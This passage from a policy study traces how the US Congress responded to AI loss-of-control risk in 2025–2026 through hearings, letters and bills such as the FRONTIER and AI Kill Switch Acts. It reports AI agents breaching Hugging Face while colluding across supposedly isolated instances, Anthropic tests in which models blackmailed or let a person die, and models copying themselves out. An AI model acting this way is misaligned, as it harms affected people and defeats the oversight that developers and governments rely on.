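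The author calls such scores "inherently subjective and noisy", and some rest on very little evidence, such as Dan Crenshaw's, which cites one podcast from 2023. The list omits Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later wrote the main House bill on frontier models, so it probably understates congressional attention.

A keyword search of transcripts for "extinction" would miss the most relevant hearing of 2025, where several members talked about AI escaping human control but nobody used that word.

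### Mark Beall's two races

That hearing took place on 25 June 2025, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the full transcript as *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Mark Beall testified for the AI Policy Network. He had co-written the Gladstone report and helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

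Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial dominance, which he described as great-power politics "played with new pieces". The second was towards superintelligence, and he called it "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it. A lead in the commercial race is an advantage, but the first country to build superintelligence may also be the first harmed by it.

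Distinguishing the commercial race from the race to superintelligence allowed Beall to agree with a committee of China hawks and still argue for caution. The distinction is weak because the same companies compete in both races with the same chips and often the same models. The "deregulation and acceleration" Beall wanted in the commercial race would also bring superintelligence closer unless someone could say where one race ends and the other begins.

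His programme had three parts, "protect, promote, and prepare". Protecting meant keeping chips and models from China, and promoting meant faster adoption at home and abroad. Under "prepare", he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and use as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he also wanted a "narrow dialogue" with China about reducing the risk. Under questioning, he added that Congress should stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through cloud services and decide when a model is too dangerous to publish openly. Ideally, he wanted federal guardrails combined with federal preemption of state laws.

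Beall's written statement, which the U.S. House of Representatives has posted, is blunter than his spoken one. He used the word "existential" three times, wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested that the country might need a treaty. He left all of this out of his spoken statement and instead promised to explain how to "assure American victory". The testing programme appears only in the spoken version. He was probably adapting to his audience, and a committee can act on a testing programme.

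### What members asked him

Seven members questioned Beall, mostly about the commercial race. Chairman John Moolenaar asked about chip smuggling, Darin LaHood about preemption and Ashley Hinson about espionage. None asked about the testing programme.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He summarised Beall as warning that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, concluded that "we have got to win", and asked whether it was risky to build data centres abroad. But Beall had said that a crisis could follow if *any* nation built superintelligence, and Johnson had treated this second race as part of the first. Johnson also asked whether too much concern for safety would slow the country down. Mahnken said "absolutely", while Clark compared safety work to the seat belts and airbags that help to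 sell cars.

Two members addressed the second race. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, credited Beall with making clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, described AI systems that would soon do their own research and asked what line China must not cross. Beall replied that the danger starts when a system can build its own successors. Moran "absolutely" agreed and repeated that America had to win.

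Some members had formed their views before the hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and announced an AGI Safety Act before any witness had spoken. Seth Moulton wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI and referred to an article he had published two years earlier. In 2024, four senators had asked committees to assess how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024).

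The most vivid evidence at the hearing came from Anthropic. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about the company's blackmail test, and Krishnamoorthi asked about another test in which a model let a fictional person die. Clark answered carefully, and the blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, found many of his answers helpful but complained that he "constantly pulled back from the brink". Beall had no product to sell and could speak more freely about superintelligence, though he too had toned down his message.

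*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, described members as showing an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". It appeared a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the breach cannot have started members' interest in loss of control.

### A former official with one race in mind

Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026 about the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026), he compared the sale to selling Beijing the propulsion systems that keep American submarines quiet.

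He tried to refute three "myths": that China's chip industry had nearly caught up, that American sales would make China dependent, and that the United States had already lost. To counter the first, he quoted another former official, Chris McGuire, who estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. He asked Congress to reverse the decision on the H200 and to press allies, especially the Netherlands and Japan, to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

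Pottinger said the Chinese military would use AI to improve biological and nuclear weapons, but he never raised superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. He asked for "durable guardrails", meaning limits on exports, so a search of the record for "guardrails" would return his remarks even though he was not advocating AI safety rules.

Members responded in the same terms. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why the country was giving up its advantage, as BusinessWorld reported. Chairman Brian Mast had said in opening the hearing that because AI helps to improve other AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026)). Mast saw self-improving AI as a reason to hurry, while Beall saw it as the point at which the danger starts.

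### The roundtable of April 2026

Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on artificial intelligence on 16 April 2026. The planned topics were growth, productivity and national defence, according to *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Eric Burlison's office. Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened by praising the industry and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

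The conversation soon grew more pessimistic, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would pass sensible rules and imagined a future ten years on in which "the house is on fire". Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution", by which he seems to have meant public anger at the effects of AI rather than an uprising by machines.

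Beall also attended. AP reported his warning that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security problems, which is the first of his two races. Many members instead brought up Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently restricted to selected customers because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's announcement about its own product therefore explains the mood at least as well as anything a former official said.

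Not everyone gave Crane the same answer. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us," although he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Rep. Dave Min's office republished the AP story in full, so he was apparently comfortable with voters seeing his worries about AI.

### Letters from May to November 2026

Senator Jim Banks wrote the earliest relevant letter on 13 May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, to five recipients, including the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury. The letter, which his office published as *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), starts with Mythos but soon turns to superintelligence and the "unresolved questions" about whether people can keep powerful AI under control. Banks asked how the government should test for loss of control, and whether companies should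 have to report a model that tries to copy itself out of their systems.

Banks, in his letter, and Beall, in his testimony, both wanted government testing for loss of control, limited talks with China, and a policy of competing while avoiding disaster. Banks considered a topic suitable for the talks if America would want the policy even knowing that China might cheat. But he rejected agreements modelled on arms control. He also called AI that outperforms people at AI research a threshold America "must reach" before China, whereas Beall saw it as a red line. Banks cited "our major AI companies" on the risks of superintelligence. He named no former official or think tank.

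A breach that OpenAI took about a week to notice became public in July. In August, Casar and colleagues requested hearings at which the chief executives would answer questions under oath. All 19 signatories were Democrats. They described the breach and similar incidents at Anthropic as a possible "canary in the coal mine" and devoted one paragraph to unemployment.

On 11 September Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, led another letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, which called for the House to stay in session until it had passed "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". The signatories were all Democrats, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*.

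Four days later, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, gathered more support for a letter to Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Its ten signatories included three Republicans: Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. They cited a review of the breach published on 26 August by METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI systems. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work in isolation, were exchanging messages, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. MeriTalk reports that the members also cited disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, and concluded that Congress could not rely on what companies chose to report about themselves.

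Beyer and his colleagues asked for laws on oversight, security and transparency, and said dozens of suitable bills already existed. Their request brought no quick result. Johnson had said that rushing would lose the race to China, and according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, he cancelled a day of votes so that the recess before the midterm elections could begin early.

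The only letter that names a think tank came after the election. In their 17 November letter to Jay Clayton, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also asked the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force to organise a national contest in using AI to find and repair software flaws. They wrote that it should build on "proposals such as the Institute for Progress's Operation Patchlight" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Naming a proposal is much stronger evidence of its influence than a resemblance between two texts. However, the proposal concerns cyber defence, and the senators did not discuss superintelligence, despite the task force's name.

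| Letter | Signatories | Main event cited | Authority named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, 13 May | 1 Republican | Release of Mythos | AI companies |
| Casar, 10 August | 19 Democrats | OpenAI and Anthropic incidents | The companies' disclosures and chief executives |
| Liccardo, 11 September | Democrats only; number not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Beyer, 15 September | 7 Democrats, 3 Republicans | Hugging Face breach | METR and Redwood Research; company disclosures |
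| Cantwell and Rounds, 17 November | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Software flaws and unauthorised AI agents | Institute for Progress, among others |

### The case that events moved Congress

A sceptic can argue from this evidence that former officials made little difference. Members of Congress acted after incidents and warnings from inside the companies, and they cited those incidents and warnings.

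Congressional activity on AI surged in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the breach, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ted Cruz said on daytime television that "this is scary stuff". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* attributes the alarm to Coxon, and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, also points to Anthropic insiders.

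Sam Silverman, a communications adviser, said in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times) that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That may be true of most, but Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had warned a Senate subcommittee in person three years earlier.

Several of the most outspoken senators in September had also taken positions earlier. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill on loss of control in 2025. Bernie Sanders announced his proposed ban on superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned, and justified it with admissions by the companies' leaders, as quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Coxon gave these senators a bigger audience but did not change their minds. The timing is also hard to interpret, because Congress spends most of August away from Washington and a slow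 response to the breach may only reflect that.

### The case that advocates had prepared members

Advocates can reply that incidents are open to interpretation. A member who heard that AI agents had broken into a company could have treated it as ordinary computer crime or as carelessness by OpenAI. Beyer's group instead called it one of several "warning shots" before "true catastrophes". To see it that way, they had to already know the idea that people might lose control of AI, which advocates had been explaining to Congress since 2023.

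Moran is the best example. He and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down advanced systems (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Members rarely write a bill in two days, so they probably had the idea before the disclosure. Thirteen months earlier, Moran had asked Beall about AI that people cannot control. But Moran explained automated AI research to the witnesses before Beall answered, so he had learned about it somewhere else.

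That source may not have been an advocate. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Congress lacks expertise and usually relies on briefings sponsored by AI companies instead. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying in one year. Other members studied AI themselves. Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies, and he cited Geoffrey Hinton when he explained why Congress could not ignore the end of humanity.

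The attendance list from the June 2025 hearing allows a crude check of whether members who heard Beall's testimony were more likely to sign the 2026 letters. Of the sixteen members who attended, one (6%) signed either letter: Ro Khanna, who signed Casar's. Together the two letters had 28 different signatories, which is also about 6% of the House. This comparison does not suggest that the hearing made a difference, but sixteen people are too few to prove anything, half of them were Republicans and so unlikely to sign Casar's letter, and one public hearing is a poor measure of contact with advocates.

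Records from before July 2026 would be far more useful. A spring 2026 draft of the Kill Switch Act with an advocate's comments would show that preparation shaped the response, as would briefing notes whose unusual wording later appeared in members' letters. Americans for Responsible Innovation used the phrase "warning shot" about the breach in July, but that phrase is too obvious to count as unusual wording.

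A researcher with lists of who had briefed whom could also compare members before and after the breach. Suppose that beforehand 20% of the members whom advocates had briefed, and 10% of the others, spoke publicly about loss of control, and that afterwards the shares were 50% and 20%. The breach and the news that followed would account for a rise of about 10 points, since members without a briefing rose by that much. The remainder,

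(50 − 20) − (20 − 10) = 20 points,

could be the effect of preparation. These figures are invented, and even real ones would need care, because advocates prefer to brief members who are already receptive. The researcher would have to show that the two groups had been moving in parallel before July, and would need to separate briefings by former officials from those by companies and scientists. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so most of the necessary calendars and drafts will become public only if members or advocates release them.

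## Tracing proposals into bills and laws

Bills and laws allow a stricter test of influence than speeches and letters do. They have dates, sponsors and fixed wording, so a researcher can check whether an advocate's proposal came first and how closely the text follows it. Dozens of AI measures were before the House and Senate, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Very few bills on catastrophic risk have become law, and those mostly direct the government to study or plan.

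### A catastrophe law that predates the campaign

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. Congress passed it that December as part of the defence bill, less than a month after ChatGPT appeared. The public statements of 2023 came too late to explain its passage. Covid-19 had given members a more obvious reason to plan for disasters.

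The Act's central phrase, "global catastrophic risk", came from researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The shared phrase shows that an academic idea reached a statute, but not who brought it to lawmakers over the next fourteen years.

The Act led to RAND's 2024 assessment but places no duty on any AI developer. A bill that orders a report costs companies nothing and gives few members of Congress a reason to object, which probably helped the Act get into the defence bill.

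### Senate proposals on extreme risks

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, published a framework for mitigating extreme AI risks. They limited it to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, so it dealt with misuse and largely left out loss of control. Developers of the largest models would have had to notify the government of their work, secure their models and obtain a licence before release. The senators left open whether an existing department or a new agency should issue the licences.

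In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues, including Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department. The title suggests that they expected an appeal to competition to win more votes than a warning about catastrophe. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired.

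The senators' framework proposed covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that President Biden had used in an executive order of October 2023 to decide which developers must report to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators in California and Utah used the same threshold in their frontier AI bills, as did the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. Legislators did not take up the much lower example thresholds in the Gladstone report. They seem more likely to reuse a proposal once an official text has adopted it, even if a later president revokes that text.

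Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's proposals became stricter. In September 2023, about six weeks after their hearing with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, they published a framework under which an independent body would license developers. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would instead have the Energy Department run a testing programme. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced system without taking part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day.

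The scientists testified before either text existed, so they could have influenced both. But Blumenthal had already raised licensing at the hearing, so it is hard to say who persuaded whom. The bill had not become law by December 2026.

Congress did pass provisions on advanced AI in the defence bill for fiscal 2026. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. One requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, which must study where advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, is heading and report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

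Six months earlier, Mark Beall had asked another House committee for a more ambitious measure, a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control. A steering committee can recommend such a programme but is not itself one. The provision reaches the outcome level because it is law, although so far it only creates a duty to consider the problem.

### A worked example: screening DNA orders

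The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) shows how the date of a text can limit a claim of influence. The first step is to record exactly what the advocates asked for. In their June 2026 letter, the Institute for Progress, the Foundation for American Innovation and the other signatories asked Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and keep detailed records.

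A bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require sellers to screen both orders and customers, with an exemption for clearly harmless material. The bill closely matches what the signatories proposed, and if it passed unchanged, they would receive the top score on a preference attainment measure.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the senators introduced the bill in February. That was about four months before the letter, so the letter cannot have influenced the original text. The organisers could still have shaped the bill in private before February, since think tanks often help staff draft bills. An email or a marked-up draft from 2025 would show this.

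The idea also appeared in several earlier documents. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have made screening compulsory. Biden's executive order that year told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept a similar condition. By 2026 a senator's aide could have found the main clause in any of these documents without meeting an advocate.

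The letter could still have helped the bill advance after June. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation described that as its purpose, and hoped Congress would act when it saw AI companies and DNA suppliers agree. One could test whether it did help by comparing the number of co-sponsors before and after the letter, or by checking whether a later version of the bill adopted one of the letter's requests.

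Even a jump in co-sponsors would leave doubt about the letter's influence. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a *New York Times* report from about the same week on public AI models that supply information about making and spreading biological weapons. A senator who joined the bill in mid-June might have read the newspaper, the letter or both. At most, the letter can be given part of the credit for whatever happened after 5 June, and there is little to credit because the bill had not become law by December.

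### The fight over preemption

Advocates of AI safety rules have won their clearest legislative victories by blocking legislation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July, senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, on a five-year version, but she withdrew her support a day later. After that, the ban's supporters had little to gain from losing narrowly, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

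Catastrophic risk was only one of the objections to the ban. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors defended their states' powers. Parents' groups worried about losing child safety laws. Musicians, and Blackburn, worried about losing Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Steve Bannon campaigned against the ban from the right, and Amodei criticised it in a newspaper article. AI safety groups also lobbied against it, but with so many other opponents, the ban could well have failed without their lobbying. Better evidence of their influence would be a senator who changed position after hearing only from them.

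Days after House leaders failed to put preemption in the defence bill, Trump tried to bypass Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states. The task force started work in January, but the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws and two other agencies' contributions had stalled by the spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

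The White House had more success with direct pressure. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then unseated a state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back.

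In Congress, each new version of preemption reached less far than the last:

| Date | Vehicle | Effect on state AI laws | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | Removed by 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Defence bill | Override of state AI laws | Left out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and threats to funding, but no direct override | Partly carried out |
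| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three-year ban on rules for how developers build models | Replaced |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Ban on new state duties for frontier developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER outline | Override of less protective laws only | Full text unreleased on 29 November |

State politicians probably did more than anyone to bring this about. They kept passing laws, which gave members of Congress something concrete to defend, and 203 state politicians from 42 states signed a letter against the June draft within two weeks of its release. AI safety groups helped write some of those state laws, so a search for the groups' names in federal documents would miss any influence they had on Congress through the states.

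Industry still wants a national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, who said on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. He wanted companies to be able to follow one set of rules in all 50 states. A federal minimum would not achieve that, because states such as California could still set stricter rules.

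### What the FRONTIER Act would do

As introduced in July 2026, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (H.R. 9925) sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Annual revenue and AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
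|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

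The two higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that spent billions secretly trying to build superintelligence but sold nothing would have only the lightest duties. This gap is worrying for anyone concerned about loss of control, since an AI system can become dangerous inside a laboratory before it becomes a product.

The verification organisations would judge whether a company had reduced the danger enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to "outweigh its catastrophic risk". Suppose a model promises benefits worth $300 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is

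0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

and the model passes. The figures are invented, and the real probability is unknown. Someone who fears extinction would also reject the idea that ordinary benefits could make up for it.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days provisionally, or for 90 days after a written finding. Breaking such an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaches of the transparency and verification rules.

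The FRONTIER Act's procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause looks like a reaction to June 2026, when the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut both models off worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions after 18 days of private negotiation, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The act would give companies a hearing and a judge, but it would also take away a broad power that an official might want in an emergency.

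### Where the FRONTIER Act's text came from

Much of the bill came from the states. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk with the same figures as the bill, 50 people and $1 billion, and nearly the same three kinds of incident. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports a law firm's view that the June draft appeared to draw on laws in California, New York and Illinois. California allows outside groups to officially sponsor bills, and Encode, an advocacy group that began as a youth movement, was one of SB 53's sponsors. Encode therefore plausibly influenced the federal definition, though indirectly.

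In 2019, Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the basic idea behind the licensed verifier scheme, which was to have private regulators under government licence. Fathom took up a version of the idea and backed a California bill based on it in 2025. In its press release on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom says it "developed and championed" the independent verification model. The dates support Fathom's claim to have promoted the scheme before Congress took it up, but the basic idea came from Clark and Hadfield.

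The bill changed considerably between June and July. The June draft covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue, required an audit every six months and protected whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group told reporters the draft did too little against the dangers of advanced AI. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

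The sponsors say they listened to outsiders. *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, credits seven weeks of "stakeholder feedback" for the narrower preemption and the sharper rules on audits and reporting. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in the announcement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Such thanks are easy for a politician to give, but the public can also compare two versions of the text and see that it changed in the direction critics had asked for. This is some of the best evidence in the field that advocacy has affected legislation.

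The Hugging Face breach is a weak alternative explanation for these changes, since OpenAI disclosed its role only two days before the bill's formal introduction. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape as a reason for transparency. But she and the bill's five other sponsors had all backed the draft in June. Although the breach alarmed many members, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed only those six sponsors in early September.

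Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, including Encode, Fathom, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Carnegie Endowment. None of the people quoted is identified as a former national security official or former member of Congress. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected it would be difficult to pass. The office chose these quotations, so they show that the bill had some supporters but not what the field as a whole thought of it.

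Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), was less supportive of the FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected to the remaining preemption and to the loss of a route for whistleblowers. The whistleblower route is important because the bill depends on companies reporting their own failures, and an employee who reported a concealed incident could lose their job.

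The next revision can also be compared with what critics requested in July. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) summarises the new outline that Trahan published on 19 November. Companies that spent at least $5 billion on AI in three years would have outside assessors on site, with access to internal models and staff. The Commerce Department would eventually assign the assessors, so that companies could no longer pick their own. If a company failed to fix a persistent problem, the department could order it to act.

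In July, Fathom had asked for almost exactly that last power. Its "priority improvement" was a way for the government to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent. The July bill had no such power, but a matching one appeared in the outline four months later. The outline also leaves stronger state laws in force, which largely meets ARI's first objection. The election gave Trahan room to make these changes, but the advocates' requests may explain which ones she made.

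### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

The bill fits well with the FRONTIER Act, under which the government could order a company to stop a model, because a company can obey that order only if it has a working off switch. The requirement is also easy to explain, which may help it win support from legislators who don't have time to study a three-tier system of audits.

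A shutdown switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. In July, OpenAI's models operated on the internet for four days before anyone stopped them. A switch controlled by the developer would also not shut down a copy that criminals had stolen or that a model had placed on someone else's computers. Advocates who fear a system clever enough to resist correction worry about these cases.

Moran addressed part of the problem in a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. No public draft shows whether an advocate suggested either bill.

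### Trump, Johnson and the voluntary accord

In September 2026, neither Speaker Mike Johnson nor Trump showed much interest in new safety laws. Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building AI, and that any regulation had to be "a partnership with the industry itself". A day later, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Common Dreams reported.

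Johnson's argument has some merit, because Congress does lack technical staff. But the FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by leaving the details to the Commerce Department and licensed specialists. Johnson's alternative would also leave companies to judge their own work.

The administration intervened in AI when it chose to, as it did with Anthropic in June, but it resisted a fixed legal duty. Trump's Executive Order 14409, also from June, made the review of frontier models before release voluntary, and officials did not publish the framework they drew up for it. Warner and four other Senate Democrats wrote to the administration that a predictable system "requires a statutory framework".

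The White House Accord of 29 September followed the same approach. Trump and six AI companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is not legally binding. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The accord partly reflects advocates' three years of requests for independent audits, but it does not make the audits compulsory, which they had also requested.

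The accord may have made legislation harder in the short term, since members who disliked regulation could now say that the president had dealt with the problem. Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework with federal safety standards and independent audits before release. She listed loss of human control among the dangers and proposed a hotline to China for serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The coalition letter to the Senate had included both the standards and the audits three weeks earlier, but by then half a dozen bills contained the same ideas.

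### The position after the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They can choose which bills reach the floor, but they would still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. A bill that only Democrats support therefore has little chance of becoming law before 2029 unless Trump signs it.

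This makes Obernolte's position important. He had not agreed to Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act by the end of November, and she was considering going ahead without him. She would gain stronger provisions but lose the Republican best placed to win over other Republicans. The bill must also be reintroduced, because unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

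Congress had sent no frontier AI safety bill to the president by early December. The AI measures that advanced in the weeks after the election dealt with other subjects. On 9 November, senators voted 73–25 to advance an energy permitting bill that includes protections for people whose electricity bills rise because of data centres. The three chip export bills in the defence package cleared their last committee objection on 3 December.

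Those bills would impose substantial restrictions, as Eastland describes them. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, although he had told Congress to leave AI safety to industry. Those positions are consistent if the danger is China. Tracking chips would also help enforce any future limit on large training runs, but that is not why most members support the bills.

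Don Beyer, Nathaniel Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members. They want the caucus to help write bills and to investigate AI failures quickly, with help from contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The caucus could give former officials a regular audience. Senators John Hickenlooper and Chris Van Hollen each proposed a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee chairs objected because they did not want to give up jurisdiction.

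### Proposals by level reached

The table shows the highest level each proposal had reached by early December 2026. A high level does not mean that advocates caused the result.

| Proposal | Highest level | Position | Evidence of advocates' influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess global catastrophic risks | Outcome | Law since 2022 | Academic vocabulary; Covid-19 is a strong rival cause |
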